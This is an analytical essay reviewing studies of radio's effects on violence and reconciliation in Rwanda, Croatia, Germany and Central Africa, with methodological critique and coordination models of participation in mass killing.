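LaBenevolencija, a non-governmental organisation, produced the radio soap opera *Musekeweya* ("New Dawn") to promote reconciliation. Censors would not have allowed its Rwandan writers to mention Hutu and Tutsi, so the writers invented two neighbouring communities to represent the two groups. In the story, land is short, the government favours one community over the other, and an attack leaves people dead, traumatised or in exile. A young couple from opposite sides then start a youth coalition for peace, defying leaders who want war. Other characters explain the programme's lessons directly, for example that mass violence builds up gradually and that people can recover from trauma.

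Paluck tested *Musekeweya* in twelve communities for *Reducing Intergroup Prejudice and Conflict Using the Media* (2009). Eight were ordinary villages, two were communities of genocide survivors, and two were Twa, a group that makes up about 1 percent of Rwandans. She paired similar communities and randomly chose one from each pair to hear *Musekeweya*. The other heard *Urunana*, a soap opera about reproductive health and AIDS. Forty adults took part in each community, 480 in all.

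Once a month for a year, Rwandan research assistants played each group that month's four 20-minute episodes on a portable stereo. They brought drinks and sat with the listeners but did not start or guide discussion. Both sets of groups met in the same way, so any difference in results should come from the programmes and not from the gatherings. *Musekeweya* was also on national radio, so Paluck asked the health groups not to listen to it that year and promised them recordings afterwards. Some people probably listened anyway, which would make the measured effect smaller than the true one.

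### What changed and what didn't

At the end of the year, *Musekeweya* listeners were no more likely than the others to agree that violence builds up gradually or that bystanders share responsibility for it. They were less likely to think that traumatised people can recover, the opposite of what the programme intended. In group discussions they also blamed violence on "evil people" more often (17.4 percent against 4.9 percent), although the writers wanted to show how ordinary people become violent. Paluck suggests that people resist messages that contradict their own experience, such as that of one participant who said the genocide "fell upon us like a sudden rain".

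Listeners' views of how people should behave changed more. Social norms are shared ideas of what people do or ought to do. *Musekeweya* listeners were more likely to say that people should speak up when they disagree, that they should talk about painful experiences, and that trusting others is not naive. They were also less likely to say they would tell their children to marry within their own group. A year of the programme would lower a 50 percent chance of saying this to about 40 percent. But listeners were no more likely than the health groups to believe that intermarriage brings peace.

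The questionnaire separates beliefs from norms less clearly than Paluck's conclusion does. Paluck counts "It is naive to trust" as a norm, but many people would call it a belief. Both sets of groups gave the same answers to "There is mistrust in my community", the statement that most plainly describes how others behave. Most measures consist of a single statement, and Paluck calls for repeating the study with several questions for each. The safest reading is that listeners changed their minds more about how to act than about why violence happens.

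The best evidence on behaviour comes from a discussion that participants believed was off the record. At a goodbye party, the researchers gave each group a stereo and recordings of *Musekeweya*, and suggested that the group decide how to share them and pay for batteries. In the health groups, someone usually proposed handing everything to the local official, and the others agreed. In the *Musekeweya* groups, people objected more often, for example by proposing that the group manage the stereo itself. Two researchers at the back wrote down what people said, and the table shows the number of dissenting opinions and of remarks about the group's ability to cooperate.

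| Pair of communities | Dissent: health drama | Dissent: *Musekeweya* | Cooperation: health drama | Cooperation: *Musekeweya* |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary villages, A | 1 | 1 | 0 | 2 |
| Ordinary villages, B | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Ordinary villages, C | 0 | 2 | 0 | 2 |
| Ordinary villages, D | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Twa | 0 | 2 | 0 | 0 |
| Genocide survivors | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 |

The numbers are very small, but counting both kinds of remark together, the *Musekeweya* group made more of them in all six pairs. If the programme had made no difference, random assignment would have produced that result only once in 64 times. The survey results are less certain than a sample of 480 suggests, because Paluck assigned twelve communities to the programmes rather than 480 individuals. She corrects for this, but the usual correction tends to understate the uncertainty when there are so few groups.

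Willingness to disagree with a proposal matters in Rwanda because officials and prominent residents recruited many of the killers face to face in 1994. But participants risked nothing by arguing about a stereo, so the trial can't show whether they would refuse an order from armed men. Paluck also didn't test how long the changes lasted.

She thinks listening together mattered, because people who hear a programme in a group also learn how their neighbours react to it. Everyone in the trial listened in a group, so the results can't show how the programme would have affected someone listening alone. Group discussion also has a risk, since other research suggests that it can push people further in the direction they already lean, whether tolerant or prejudiced.

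### Government radio after the genocide

*Erasing Ethnicity?* (Blouin and Mukand, 2019) builds on this trial and on a second 2009 paper about the soap opera, by Paluck and Donald Green. Blouin and Mukand say that the second paper also found more tolerance of dissent and openness to intermarriage. That paper is not independent confirmation, because Green had helped to plan Paluck's trial. Blouin and Mukand asked whether everyday government broadcasting had also changed how Hutu and Tutsi treated each other.

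President Paul Kagame's RPF government has made a common Rwandan identity a priority. The law forbids public mention of ethnicity and punishes "genocide ideology", a vague offence that can include mocking or belittling others. Radio Rwanda, still the state station, promotes the official view. In over 50 hours of programmes coded by a research assistant, Radio Rwanda was more than five times as likely as private stations to broadcast positive statements about national identity.

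In 2013 and 2014, Blouin and Mukand ran experiments with 438 farmers from 52 villages. Roughly half lived where they could receive Radio Rwanda clearly. They compared villages in the same district, controlling for distance to the transmitters, past RTLM coverage and many other differences. Blouin and Mukand were not allowed to ask about ethnicity, so they asked whether people were eligible for a fund for genocide survivors, which is open only to Tutsi.

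In the first experiment, which looked like a memory test, each farmer saw photographs of four Hutu and four Tutsi men and heard a neutral statement about each, such as that he liked long walks. The farmers then earned money for correctly matching the statements to the photographs. The researchers were interested in the mistakes, because someone who keeps confusing one Tutsi with another Tutsi, but seldom with a Hutu, has probably sorted the men by ethnicity.

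The farmers then chose five strangers as possible partners for a task that required cooperation. They also played a trust game, in which one player received 600 francs, about a day's wage, and could send any part of it to a partner. The researchers doubled the amount sent, and the partner decided how much to return. Some players made their offers in private, while others knew the researchers would post their offers on a public board.

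| Measure | Average without reception | Estimated effect of Radio Rwanda |
|---|---|---|
| Memory errors within one ethnic group | 86% of errors | 10 to 13 points lower |
| Partners chosen from the other group | 42% of those possible | 16 to 17 points higher |
| Private offer to someone from the other group | 325 francs | 149 to 169 francs higher |
| Public offer to someone from the other group | 355 francs | No clear effect |

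Radio Rwanda reception lowered the share of memory errors that confused members of the same ethnic group from 86 percent to roughly 75. Random guessing would have produced about 42 percent, so most farmers still sorted strangers by ethnicity.

The trust game shows the largest effect but is the weakest evidence. Only 92 people played the private version with someone from the other group. In simple averages, offers were lower in villages with reception, and the positive effect appears only after Blouin and Mukand control for differences between places. Those controls may be right, but a result that changes sign because of them needs other support, and the memory test and the choice of partners provide some.

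### Could people have been hiding their views?

Critics of the Rwandan government, including Thomson and Ingelaere (both cited by Blouin and Mukand), argue that people only pretend to get along because they fear informers and punishment. If so, listeners to government radio might just know better than other Rwandans what they are supposed to say.

Paluck's trial shows that people in Rwanda adjust their answers in front of others. In private interviews, the health groups and the *Musekeweya* groups reported the same high level of mistrust in their communities. When people spoke in front of their neighbours, 39 percent of the health groups' comments denied that there was any mistrust, compared with 7 percent in the *Musekeweya* groups. The soap opera seems to have made people more candid, the opposite of what we would expect if it had only taught them the approved answers.

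Blouin and Mukand use two of their experiments to answer the critics. Farmers had little reason to fake the memory test, because they would have thought it measured memory. In the trust game, the researchers could compare what people offered in public with what they offered in private. Outside Radio Rwanda's range, people were more generous in public, as the critics would predict. Blouin and Mukand estimate the difference at over 25 percent, but average offers to the other group differ by only about 9 percent, and the difference isn't statistically significant in every version of the analysis. Within range, public and private offers were much the same.

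The memory test is the stronger reply, but it measures whether people notice ethnicity. Someone can stop sorting strangers into Hutu and Tutsi without coming to like the other group. However, Blouin and Mukand find that people who sorted less by ethnicity offered more to the other group in private.

Participants also had limited privacy in the private game. The government had approved the project, village representatives supplied the lists of possible participants, and a researcher watched every offer. Blouin and Mukand accept that people with and without radio may have trusted the promise of confidentiality to different degrees. Fear alone is unlikely to explain all the results, but it may have contributed to some of them.

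They also warn that the improvement may not last if the government changes and that changing attitudes is probably easier in an autocracy without a free press. Neither they nor Paluck measured violence.

### Calling fighters home

The best evidence that radio can reduce killing comes from the war against the Lord's Resistance Army (LRA), which Joseph Kony founded in northern Uganda in 1988. The LRA abducted children to fight for it and killed people it suspected of disloyalty. Uganda offered LRA members an amnesty in 2000, but many were afraid to go home, so two stations in northern Uganda began to broadcast "come home" programmes. In 2008 a military offensive scattered the LRA across remote parts of the Democratic Republic of Congo, South Sudan and the Central African Republic. The United Nations mission in Congo and the American organisation Invisible Children then helped to build and expand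 stations in those areas.

In the programmes, parents told their children they would be welcome and forgiven. Former fighters said they were free and in good health, and gave practical advice on surrendering. One urged an LRA soldier to bring his men to the Ugandan army or the United Nations at either of two named places.

*The Reach of Radio* (Armand, Atwell and Gomes, 2020) estimated the effects of these broadcasts between 2008 and 2015. The researchers divided the region into squares of about 14 by 14 kilometres and used the terrain to calculate how well each square could receive the 19 stations involved. They also recorded how long each station broadcast the messages every day. Because the network grew, they could follow the same squares as exposure increased, much as Adena and colleagues followed German towns from one election to the next.

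More messaging led to more defections and to fewer deaths, attacks on civilians, and clashes with security forces. In Armand and colleagues' 2018 working paper, an extra 20 minutes of messaging a day lowered deaths by about 3 percent and raised the number of people returning from the LRA by about 1 percent. Small amounts of messaging had almost no effect, but more than an hour a day cut deaths by nearly 15 percent. The broadcasts did not reduce abductions, and looting increased, perhaps because groups that had lost members struggled to feed themselves.

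*Rebel radio* (2020), the American Economic Association's summary of the published article, gives totals for the whole period of about 1,151 fewer deaths and 297 additional returnees, or 14 percent of the 2,073 returnees on record. The totals in the 2018 draft were roughly twice as high, so the direction of the effect is more certain than its size. LRA groups were also mobile. If some moved out of range of the stations, part of the violence may have moved with them, and the true number of lives saved would be lower.

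Former fighters credited radio with much more influence than the Rwandan prisoners Straus questioned did. In a survey by Armand and colleagues in northern Congo, 67 percent said the broadcasts had influenced their decision to return. But the survey covered only people who had left, and those who heard the same messages and stayed might have answered differently.

### Why a fighter need not change his mind about the war

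Information about a safe return can persuade a fighter to escape even if his opinion of Kony and the war doesn't change. An abducted fighter may have wanted to leave for years but stayed because he expected soldiers to shoot him or his village to reject him. If he then hears a former comrade describe life at home, he has reason to think his chances are better than he feared, and he may risk escaping.

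The programmes also appealed to emotion, and a mother's plea might make a committed fighter want to go home. Armand and colleagues can't separate the two influences because the stations broadcast both kinds of message. They found that the messages worked better when the price of cotton rose, but could not establish why. Fighters may have made a practical calculation, since farming would then have offered them a better living if they left.

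Broadcasts that tell fighters how to surrender also remind civilians that the fighters are nearby. A 2016 study by Rigterink and Schomerus, which Armand and colleagues cite, found that the messages made civilians in South Sudan more anxious and more afraid of an LRA attack.

RTLM had told Hutu that nobody would hold them accountable for killing, and the "come home" programmes told fighters that they could stop without being punished for what they had done. Both promises were believable because people in power backed them. More than 27,000 former combatants had returned under the Ugandan amnesty by 2015, so the stations could broadcast people who had received the amnesty the government promised. Without it, the same appeals would probably have persuaded fewer fighters to risk returning.

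## How far can estimates from historical radio coverage be trusted?

Comparisons of places with good and bad reception are better evidence that broadcasts changed people's behavior than of how much they changed it. The four main studies used very different data.

| Study | Transmitters | Places compared | Outcome | Check on listening | Main uncertainty |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rwanda: Yanagizawa-Drott | 2 | 1,065 villages | People prosecuted for violence | None | Few transmitters, imprecise estimates |
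| Germany: Adena and colleagues | National network | Localities, followed across elections | Nazi vote, party membership, letters, deportations | Subscription records, 1931–1933 | Repression grew in the same weeks as Nazi radio |
| Croatia: DellaVigna and colleagues | Serbian public radio's network | 139 villages, 16 with reception | Extreme nationalist vote, graffiti | Street survey of 70 people | Smaller effect when only terrain counts |
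| Central Africa: Armand and colleagues | 19 stations | Squares of 14 by 14 km, 2008–2015 | Deaths, attacks, returning fighters | Survey of fighters who had returned | Armed groups moved around |

If the villages provide less independent evidence than their number suggests, that only widens the range of plausible values around an estimate. But the estimate itself could be wrong if something associated with good reception, rather than the radio itself, caused the violence.

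The findings on German elections and on defection are less likely to be overturned, because those studies followed the same places over time, which removes the effect of any permanent differences between places. The Rwanda and Croatia studies had to compare different villages with one another.

### Neighbouring villages resemble each other

In a hypothetical commune of eight villages, a ridge blocks the radio signal to the four southern ones. The four northern villages have reception and more killers, but an energetic militia leader also happens to live among them. A researcher who treats the villages as independent would compare four cases with four, but if the leader made the difference, there is really only one case on each side.

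Kelly (2019) drew attention to this problem in *The standard errors of persistence*, which examines research that traces modern differences between places to their distant past. In a later paper with the same title, Conley and Kelly (2024) scattered 250 imaginary towns over a square. They gave each town two unrelated numbers, both of which varied gradually across the map, and tested whether one predicted the other. The usual measure is the t-statistic, an estimate divided by its standard error. If neighbouring towns did not resemble each other, it would exceed 2 by chance in about 5 percent of trials. When the standard errors were calculated without accounting for the resemblance, it exceeded 2 in 38 percent of trials and exceeded 4 in 8 percent.

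Yanagizawa-Drott corrects for the resemblance by allowing for any similarity between villages less than 50 kilometres apart and assuming none beyond that distance. The choice of cutoff matters. In Conley and Kelly's simulations, a cutoff of a tenth of the square's width considerably reduced the number of false results but still left too many, because the resemblance extended further.

For Rwanda, a cutoff of 50 kilometres is much more cautious, because the country's area is only about 26,000 square kilometres, equal to a square some 160 kilometres wide. Yanagizawa-Drott also reports that his results hold with a cutoff of 100 kilometres, and when he groups villages by district. But a circle with a radius of 50 kilometres covers about 30 percent of Rwanda, so even that cutoff leaves few regions that count as independent, and a standard error based on few regions is itself uncertain.

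Comparing villages within the same commune probably does more than the cutoff to make the Rwandan estimate reliable. About a third of the 30 persistence results that Conley and Kelly examined lost significance once they added simple controls for broad geographical trends. The commune comparison already removes most such trends from the Rwandan data.

However, he has less room for error, because his t-statistics are mostly between 2 and 3, while persistence studies often report 4 or 5. The table shows how much larger his standard errors could be before each result lost significance at the 5 percent level.

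| Effect of RTLM | t-statistic | Room for a larger standard error |
|---|---|---|
| All violence, own coverage | 2.06 to 2.24 | 5 to 14% |
| Militia violence, own coverage | 2.44 to 2.64 | 24 to 35% |
| Individual violence, own coverage | 1.70 to 1.93 | None |
| Militia violence, nearby coverage | 2.65 to 2.74 | 35 to 40% |

If the true standard error for all violence were 50 percent larger than he calculates, the best estimate would still be that full RTLM coverage increased violence by 62 percent. The plausible range would run from a fall of about 19 percent to more than a tripling, so the estimate would no longer be statistically significant, but that would not mean RTLM had no effect.

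### The spillover estimate depends on small differences

The effect of nearby coverage looks the most secure in the table, but it is estimated from small differences between villages, a weakness that its t-statistic doesn't reflect. Two villages a few kilometres apart have almost the same neighbours, so their nearby coverage is almost the same. In Yanagizawa-Drott's data, a village's commune, terrain and own coverage account for about 96 percent of the variation in nearby coverage. The remaining differences in nearby coverage are typically about 4 percentage points.

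For the differences in nearby coverage he could actually compare, his coefficient of 2.04 therefore means that a village with 4 points more coverage had about 8 percent more militia prosecutions. He extrapolates to differences more than four times as large to get his figure of 48 percent for an 18-point increase. The extrapolation may be right, but about 16,500 of the 51,000 participants he attributes to RTLM depend on it.

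When differences are this small, a chance pattern across the map could also most easily be mistaken for an effect. Conley and Kelly propose a direct test, which replaces the real variable with thousands of artificial maps that vary just as gradually and counts how often they appear to have an effect. For the typical persistence study they examined, artificial maps produced a "significant" result 27 percent of the time instead of the expected 5 percent. Yanagizawa-Drott's test with Radio Rwanda is similar but uses only one alternative map.

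In *The standard errors of persistence* on VoxEU, Kelly also recommends a simpler check, the Moran statistic, which measures how much neighbouring places resemble each other. He advises some caution about any regression on spatial data published without it. Yanagizawa-Drott's article doesn't report one.

### What this means for the other studies

Conley and Kelly also applied a stricter method to the 30 persistence studies. They added flexible controls for location, then calculated the uncertainty by dividing the map into a few large regions, usually four. Only two results remained significant at the 5 percent level, and two more at the 10 percent level. They stress that this doesn't disprove the others, since an effect may exist even if the data don't allow a precise estimate.

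One of the 30 studies, by Voigtländer and Voth, links medieval pogroms to persecution under the Nazis. None of the 30 is about radio, but this one gave Adena and colleagues one of their two measures of earlier anti-Semitism. The link held up when Conley and Kelly added simple geographical trends. But 26 of the 30 studies failed the stricter test even at the 10 percent level, so relying on the medieval measure alone would still be unwise. The similar pattern that Adena and colleagues find with votes from 1924 is therefore important.

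Correcting standard errors may weaken results less in studies that follow places over time. *Understanding Persistence*, another paper by Kelly, covers 25 studies and reports that correction usually raised standard errors substantially in comparisons made at a single time, but lowered them in data that followed the same places. If the same is true of radio studies, the correction would weaken the Rwandan and Croatian results more than those on the German elections and the defections.

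### Few transmitters

A ridge that blocks a radio signal can also hinder travel. If a ridge lies between a village and Mount Muhe, militiamen from the north-west may have found the village harder to reach, and its inhabitants may have had less contact with that region before the war. The village could then have had fewer prosecutions because of this isolation, even if nobody there would have listened to RTLM with a clear signal.

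Local coincidences matter more here because RTLM had only two transmitters. A village within reach of the signal nearly always had a clear path to Mount Muhe or Kigali. With dozens of transmitters around the country, some villages would be exposed to one in the north and others to one in the south, so the coincidences would tend to cancel out. Studying 1,065 villages doesn't solve the problem, because their reception all depends on the same two sites.

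Yanagizawa-Drott's geographical controls reduce the risk. His comparison with Radio Rwanda helps less. Because that station had eight transmitters, the comparison can show whether villages in open terrain were generally more violent, but not whether villages open to the north-west were.

A better test would be to place an imaginary transmitter on each of several peaks near Mount Muhe, calculate which villages it would have reached, and check whether those villages also had more prosecutions after allowing for real RTLM coverage. If they did, terrain would be a likelier explanation than the broadcasts. This is one of the few checks that could overturn the Rwandan estimate rather than just make it less precise.

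Technical mistakes also matter more when there are few transmitters. Witnesses dispute the power of the Mount Muhe transmitter, and an error in that figure would change the predicted coverage of many villages at once, whereas an error in one village's recorded altitude would affect only one observation.

The main weakness of the Croatian study is that only 16 villages could receive Serbian radio clearly. If those villages lie in a few clusters, they amount to only a few independent cases. The defection study is stronger in this respect because it uses 19 stations whose coverage and airtime grew over the years.

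Changes in reception over time can also help researchers estimate radio's effects where the transmitters stay the same. Danning cites research by Gagliarducci and colleagues on the BBC's broadcasts to Italy during the Second World War. They found that resistance activity varied with reception, which sunspots made better or worse. Danning prefers such designs to comparisons between places because people can walk to a place with better reception.

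### Logarithms and villages with no cases

Yanagizawa-Drott adds one case to every village's count so that he can take logarithms for villages with no cases. This is common in economics, but Chen and Roth (2024) show in *Logs with Zeros?* that it makes the result depend on the unit of measurement.

For a village of 4,850 people, the average in his sample, the table shows how much the logarithm, taken after adding one, rises when prosecutions increase from 0 to 1 and from 100 to 200.

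| Increase in prosecutions | Counted in people | Counted per 1,000 inhabitants |
|---|---|---|
| From 0 to 1 | 0.69 | 0.19 |
| From 100 to 200 | 0.69 | 0.67 |

Changing the unit barely changes the estimated effect in the village that already had many cases, but shrinks it by almost three quarters in the village that had none. Neither estimate for the second village is correct, because an increase from zero can't be expressed as a percentage. If radio affects whether a village has any cases at all, a researcher can get an effect of any size by choosing the unit.

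The problem is often serious in practice. In *Logs with zeros?*, Chen and Roth re-estimated results from recent papers in a leading economics journal that used a similar transformation. Multiplying the outcome by 100, as in converting dollars to cents, changed the estimated effect by more than 100 percent in half of the papers. According to the World Bank's Development Impact blog, the choice of unit can also change whether a result is statistically significant.

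For all violence in Rwanda, the problem is probably small, because only 20 of the 1,065 villages, or 2 percent, had no prosecutions. According to Chen and Roth, rescaling the outcome changes the coefficient by roughly the logarithm of the change in scale times the effect on the share of villages with any cases. Adding 0.01 instead of 1 is equivalent to making the unit a hundred times smaller, and the logarithm of 100 is about 4.6. If full RTLM coverage had led to at least one prosecution in each of those 20 villages, the coefficient would rise by about 4.6 × 0.02, or 0.09. That is much less than the estimate of 0.484, and Yanagizawa-Drott reports that his results hold when he leaves out the 20 villages.

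Militia violence could be more of a problem. When he studies militias, a village with a hundred individual cases and no militia cases also counts as a zero, and he doesn't say how many such villages there were. That number matters because the militia results are his strongest.

Chen and Roth suggest Poisson regression as one alternative. It estimates the percentage change in the average number of prosecutions, which is well defined even when some villages have none. It would also be better suited to estimating the national total. A regression on logarithms gives a village with 40 cases as much influence on the coefficient as one with 2,000, although the second adds fifty times as many people to the total. If RTLM had a smaller proportional effect in the most violent villages, the estimate of 51,000 is too high.

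However, a few extreme villages would have more influence on a Poisson estimate, as they do when Yanagizawa-Drott uses plain numbers of prosecutions. Neither approach is clearly better, so the estimated national total depends partly on a choice that the data can't settle.

### The missing villages

Yanagizawa-Drott's sample lacks 448 of Rwanda's 1,513 villages. He thinks the gaps are mostly accidental and mainly make his estimates less precise, but the missing villages had fewer prosecutions on average. The sample covers 70 percent of villages but 81 percent of prosecutions, so the missing villages averaged about 214 prosecutions each, compared with 389 in the sample. Some of the difference may come from villages near the northern and north-eastern borders, which he left out because the software predicted their radio reception wrongly. Only 1.9 percent of all prosecutions took place there,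 and he says including them doesn't change his main results.

When he scales up to the whole country, he uses the sample's share of prosecutions rather than its share of villages, so he doesn't assume that the missing villages were equally violent. He does assume that RTLM was responsible for the same proportion of their violence. If RTLM had no effect there, his national estimate would fall from about 51,000 to about 41,000, which is well within the range of roughly 9,000 to 93,000 that his standard errors imply.

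### Selective results

Suppose twenty teams each study a different broadcast, and none of the broadcasts had any effect. On average, one team will still find an effect significant at the 5 percent level. If journals publish only that study, readers will see the false result and none of the nineteen correct ones.

Selecting statistically significant results also exaggerates real effects. Suppose the true coefficient for RTLM's effect on all violence was 0.25, about half of Yanagizawa-Drott's estimate, and many researchers independently estimated it with his standard error of 0.235. Fewer than one in five would get an estimate above 0.46, the threshold for significance, and those estimates would average 0.59, more than twice the true value.

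A single researcher can cause the same problem by trying several versions of an analysis and reporting the most striking one. Conley and Kelly think choosing favourable variables or a favourable period might push a t-statistic past 1.96, but could not produce the much larger values common in persistence research. Yanagizawa-Drott's t-statistics are close enough to 1.96 for such choices to matter.

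Nothing suggests that he searched for a favourable result. His estimates change little when he adds controls, and he kept the software's default setting for how strong a signal must be to count as reception. The findings on education and the size of the Tutsi minority deserve more caution, because a researcher can divide villages in many ways and some divisions will show a difference by chance.

Journals publish studies that find no effect. Danning cites Crabtree and colleagues, who found no association between West German television and protests in East Germany. He also lists studies that link mobile phone coverage to more violence in Africa and to fewer attacks on government and coalition troops in Iraq. A convincing finding that RTLM made no difference would probably have interested journal editors too, because it would have contradicted what most people believed. Selective publication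 may still have inflated the published estimates, but it is unlikely to explain all the findings.

### Reanalysis

Danning kept Yanagizawa-Drott's original model when he tested whether RTLM coverage helps to predict violence. His reanalysis therefore doesn't show whether the result would hold if he had treated neighbouring villages or zeros differently.

In the Croatian and central African studies, the researchers' own checks and revisions made some estimates much smaller but did not change their direction. Such checks are useful, but they usually rely on the original data and many of the original assumptions, so an independent reanalysis would be more convincing.

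Some of the most useful tests for Rwanda need no new evidence. Other researchers could use Danning's public replication files to fit a Poisson model, try artificial coverage maps, and estimate RTLM's effect separately in several large regions. Yanagizawa-Drott's result held when he left out one district at a time, so no single district produced it, but the effect may not appear throughout the country. When Conley and Kelly estimated effects region by region, two thirds of the persistence studies had at least one region where the effect ran in the opposite direction.

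## Did the broadcasts change minds or coordinate action?

Even if RTLM drew about 51,000 people into the violence, that number doesn't show why they joined. Yanagizawa-Drott opens his 2009 drafts by quoting a killer who told Straus that people would not have joined the attacks "if the radio had not declared things". The killer may have meant that the broadcasts convinced people that Tutsi were dangerous, or that a public declaration told them the attacks had begun and they were free to join.

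If the broadcasts worked by changing attitudes, their effect on each listener would not depend on how many others were listening. A farmer who had come to fear his Tutsi neighbours would be more willing to attack them whether his was the only radio in the village or one of a hundred. The number of killers should therefore rise steadily with the number of listeners. Listeners would also have to believe at least part of what they heard, and some of their hostility should outlast the broadcasts.

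Coordination signals work by shaping what listeners expect their neighbours, the authorities and the militias to do. Hutu men had good reason to take RTLM's signals seriously. Yanagizawa-Drott notes that militias and the army killed thousands of Hutu who opposed the new government. Killers, meanwhile, kept what they looted, and one told Hatzfeld that "the taxmen ignored us."

The number of people who hear a message affects how many will join the killing, but not how the government will treat those who kill or those who refuse. A man listening alone could therefore also respond to news about that treatment.

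### Thresholds

*Threshold Models of Collective Behavior* (Granovetter 1978) defines a person's threshold for joining a riot as the share of the group he would have to see join first. Joining becomes safer as a riot grows, because the police are less likely to catch any one rioter. Thresholds differ because some people need more safety than others or have less to gain. People with a threshold of zero will riot even if nobody else does.

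Granovetter imagines 100 people in a square, each with a threshold, which is the number of others who must be rioting before that person joins in. The thresholds run 0, 1, 2 and so on up to 99. The person with threshold 0 breaks a window, the person with threshold 1 joins him, the two of them bring in the person with threshold 2, and eventually all 100 are rioting. If the person with threshold 1 is replaced by someone with threshold 2, the first man still breaks a window, but nobody follows. A newspaper would report a crowd of radicals in the first case and a lone troublemaker among solid citizens in the second, although the two crowds differ by only one person.

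In Granovetter's model, the share of people rioting in the next period equals the share whose thresholds are no higher than the share rioting now. If 60 percent are rioting now, everyone with a threshold of 60 percent or less will be rioting next. The riot stops growing when the share rioting stays the same from one period to the next.

A handful of men willing to kill before others joined in could therefore explain why one Rwandan village had many killers and another had few, even if hatred of Tutsi was no stronger in the first.

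### Common knowledge

Granovetter's rioters respond to what others are already doing, but people can also act first because they expect others to join. In *Rational Ritual*, Chwe (2001) studies coordination problems, in which each person wants to take part in a joint action only if others do. His examples include an antigovernment protest.

Suppose an organiser writes privately to a thousand people and asks them to protest on Saturday. A recipient who would go only with a large crowd can't tell whether anyone else received a letter. Even if he knows that others did, they may not know that he received one, and may stay at home because they don't expect him to come. Chwe argues that a message like this can succeed only if each person knows that the others know about it.

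An announcement on a station that everyone listens to removes most of this doubt by creating common knowledge: everyone knows what was announced, knows that the others know it, and so on. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Common Knowledge*, David Hume argued in 1740 that people can coordinate only if they all know what behaviour to expect.

*Culture, Circles, and Commercials* (Chwe, 1998) uses the same reasoning to explain why companies advertise "social" goods on popular and expensive television shows. A viewer hears about the product and knows that millions of other people just did too. RTLM had a similar advantage over leaflets, because it was the country's most popular station and people often listened together.

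Common knowledge increases participation only if each person gains more from joining when more others join, a condition called strategic complementarity. Attacks can meet this condition because each attacker faces less risk in a larger group. But when men loot the same houses, each gets less as more join, and some may stay home because others will do the killing anyway.

### A village of 100 men

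In a hypothetical village, 100 men could join an attack. Ten would attack whatever the others did. Another 30 would join if they expected 30 others to take part, and the remaining 60 would join if they expected 60 others. Without any message, only the first ten attack.

A persuader now talks to the men one at a time and convinces five of the thirty to attack regardless of what anyone else does. Fifteen men take part in total. The other 25 of the thirty stay at home because they still won't attack unless 30 others join them.

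A radio announcement can have a much larger effect without changing anyone's opinion of the victims. Suppose it makes all the men expect 40 attackers. That is enough to persuade the ten and the thirty to join, but not the sixty. So 40 men attack, as expected, and they do so only because they expected one another to.

| Message | Participants |
|---|---|
| None | 10 |
| Private persuasion of 5 of the thirty | 15 |
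| Private persuasion of 19 of the thirty | 29 |
| Private persuasion of 20 of the thirty | 40 |
| Public message that makes all expect 20 | 10 |
| Public message that makes all expect 40 | 40 |
| Public message that makes all expect 80 | 100 |

Private persuasion can also set off a larger attack. Once the persuader has convinced 20 of the thirty, the last ten join because they can see 30 men attacking. But he has to win over those 20 one by one, and each of the first 19 adds only himself to the attack.

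A public message fails if too few people hear it. Suppose the men know how many others are listening. At least 21 of the thirty must hear the announcement, because together with the ten who need no company they make 31, which gives each listener the 30 companions he needs. If only 20 hear it, each can count on at most 29 others, and all thirty stay at home.

If the signal reaches the same share of every group, it therefore has no effect until coverage reaches 70 percent. Participation then jumps from 10 to 40, because the rest of the thirty join once they see 31 attackers. With other thresholds, the jump would come at a different level of coverage, but researchers who suspect coordination look for a sudden rise of this kind.

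### The public-signal model

In his working paper of November 2009, Yanagizawa-Drott turned similar reasoning into a model he could test. A Hutu man who stays out of an attack gets nothing. If he joins, he gets:

payoff = *v* + *a* × *h* / *t*

Here *v* is the value to a man of attacking, regardless of how many others join. It depends on factors such as what else he could do with his time and the advantage of striking first. The share of Hutu who take part is *h*, and *t* is the size of the Tutsi minority relative to the Hutu majority. The number *a* measures how much he gains from others taking part. It is positive if there is strategic complementarity, and negative if attackers get in one another's way.

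Nobody knows *v* exactly. Each man has some private information about it, and men with reception also hear a broadcast about it. A man without a radio joins if his estimate of *v* is at least −*a*/(2*t*). A man whose estimate equals this threshold has no reason to think the others are more or less eager than he is, so he expects half of them to join. With *h* at one half, his payoff from joining is zero.

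For example, suppose *a* is 0.2. If there is one Tutsi for every ten Hutu, a man will join as long as he puts *v* at −1 or higher. If there are four Tutsi for every ten Hutu, he will join only if he puts *v* at −0.25 or higher, because having others join him protects him less against a larger group.

A broadcast that makes violence sound worthwhile affects listeners in two ways. It raises their own estimate of *v*, which Yanagizawa-Drott calls the fundamentals effect. It also leads them to expect more men to join, because they know that everyone else with reception has heard it. He calls this the strategic effect, and it grows with coverage. In one numerical example, he chooses values that make the fundamentals effect close to zero, and participation still rises steeply once coverage is high.

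In the model, people without reception don't know that the broadcasts exist. That assumption doesn't fit Rwanda well, because Rwandans passed on what they had heard.

The model also combines two influences in *v*, since a broadcast can raise it either by making listeners hate Tutsi or by telling them that the police will look away. Testing the model can show whether men responded to one another, but not whether those who responded on their own had changed their attitudes or had only learned that they would go unpunished.

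### Signs of coordination in Rwanda

The table compares the published results with two predictions, one assuming that each listener responded independently and the other that men were more willing to join when others did.

| Comparison | Expected if listeners respond alone | Expected if they respond to one another | Militia violence | Individual violence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| More coverage in the village | Steady rise | Little effect, then a jump | Jump | No jump |
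| Larger Tutsi minority | Same effect of radio | Weaker effect of radio | No clear difference | Weaker effect |
| More coverage nearby | No effect, unless people pass on the news | More violence | More violence | No clear effect |

Militia violence fits the coordination account in two of the three comparisons, and individual violence in only one. The case for coordination was stronger in the November 2009 draft. In that draft, combined militia and individual violence stayed flat until coverage reached 60 to 70 percent and then rose sharply, and radio had an effect only where the Tutsi minority was small. Yanagizawa-Drott argued that only strategic complementarity could explain either result, and that the broadcasts worked only when people knew many others in the village were listening.

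In the published article, neither result holds for both kinds of violence, and his conclusions became more cautious. He called RTLM a coordination device in the 2009 draft, wrote in the 2012 version that mass media can "in part" affect conflict this way, and by 2014 accepted several interpretations.

The jump also depends on only 104 villages, those with reception in at least half their area. Even if the jump is real, it could come from changed attitudes. A man who hears an accusation on the radio and then from several neighbours may believe it more firmly than a man who hears it once. Yanagizawa-Drott mentions this possibility, which would also make attitudes change most where coverage was highest.

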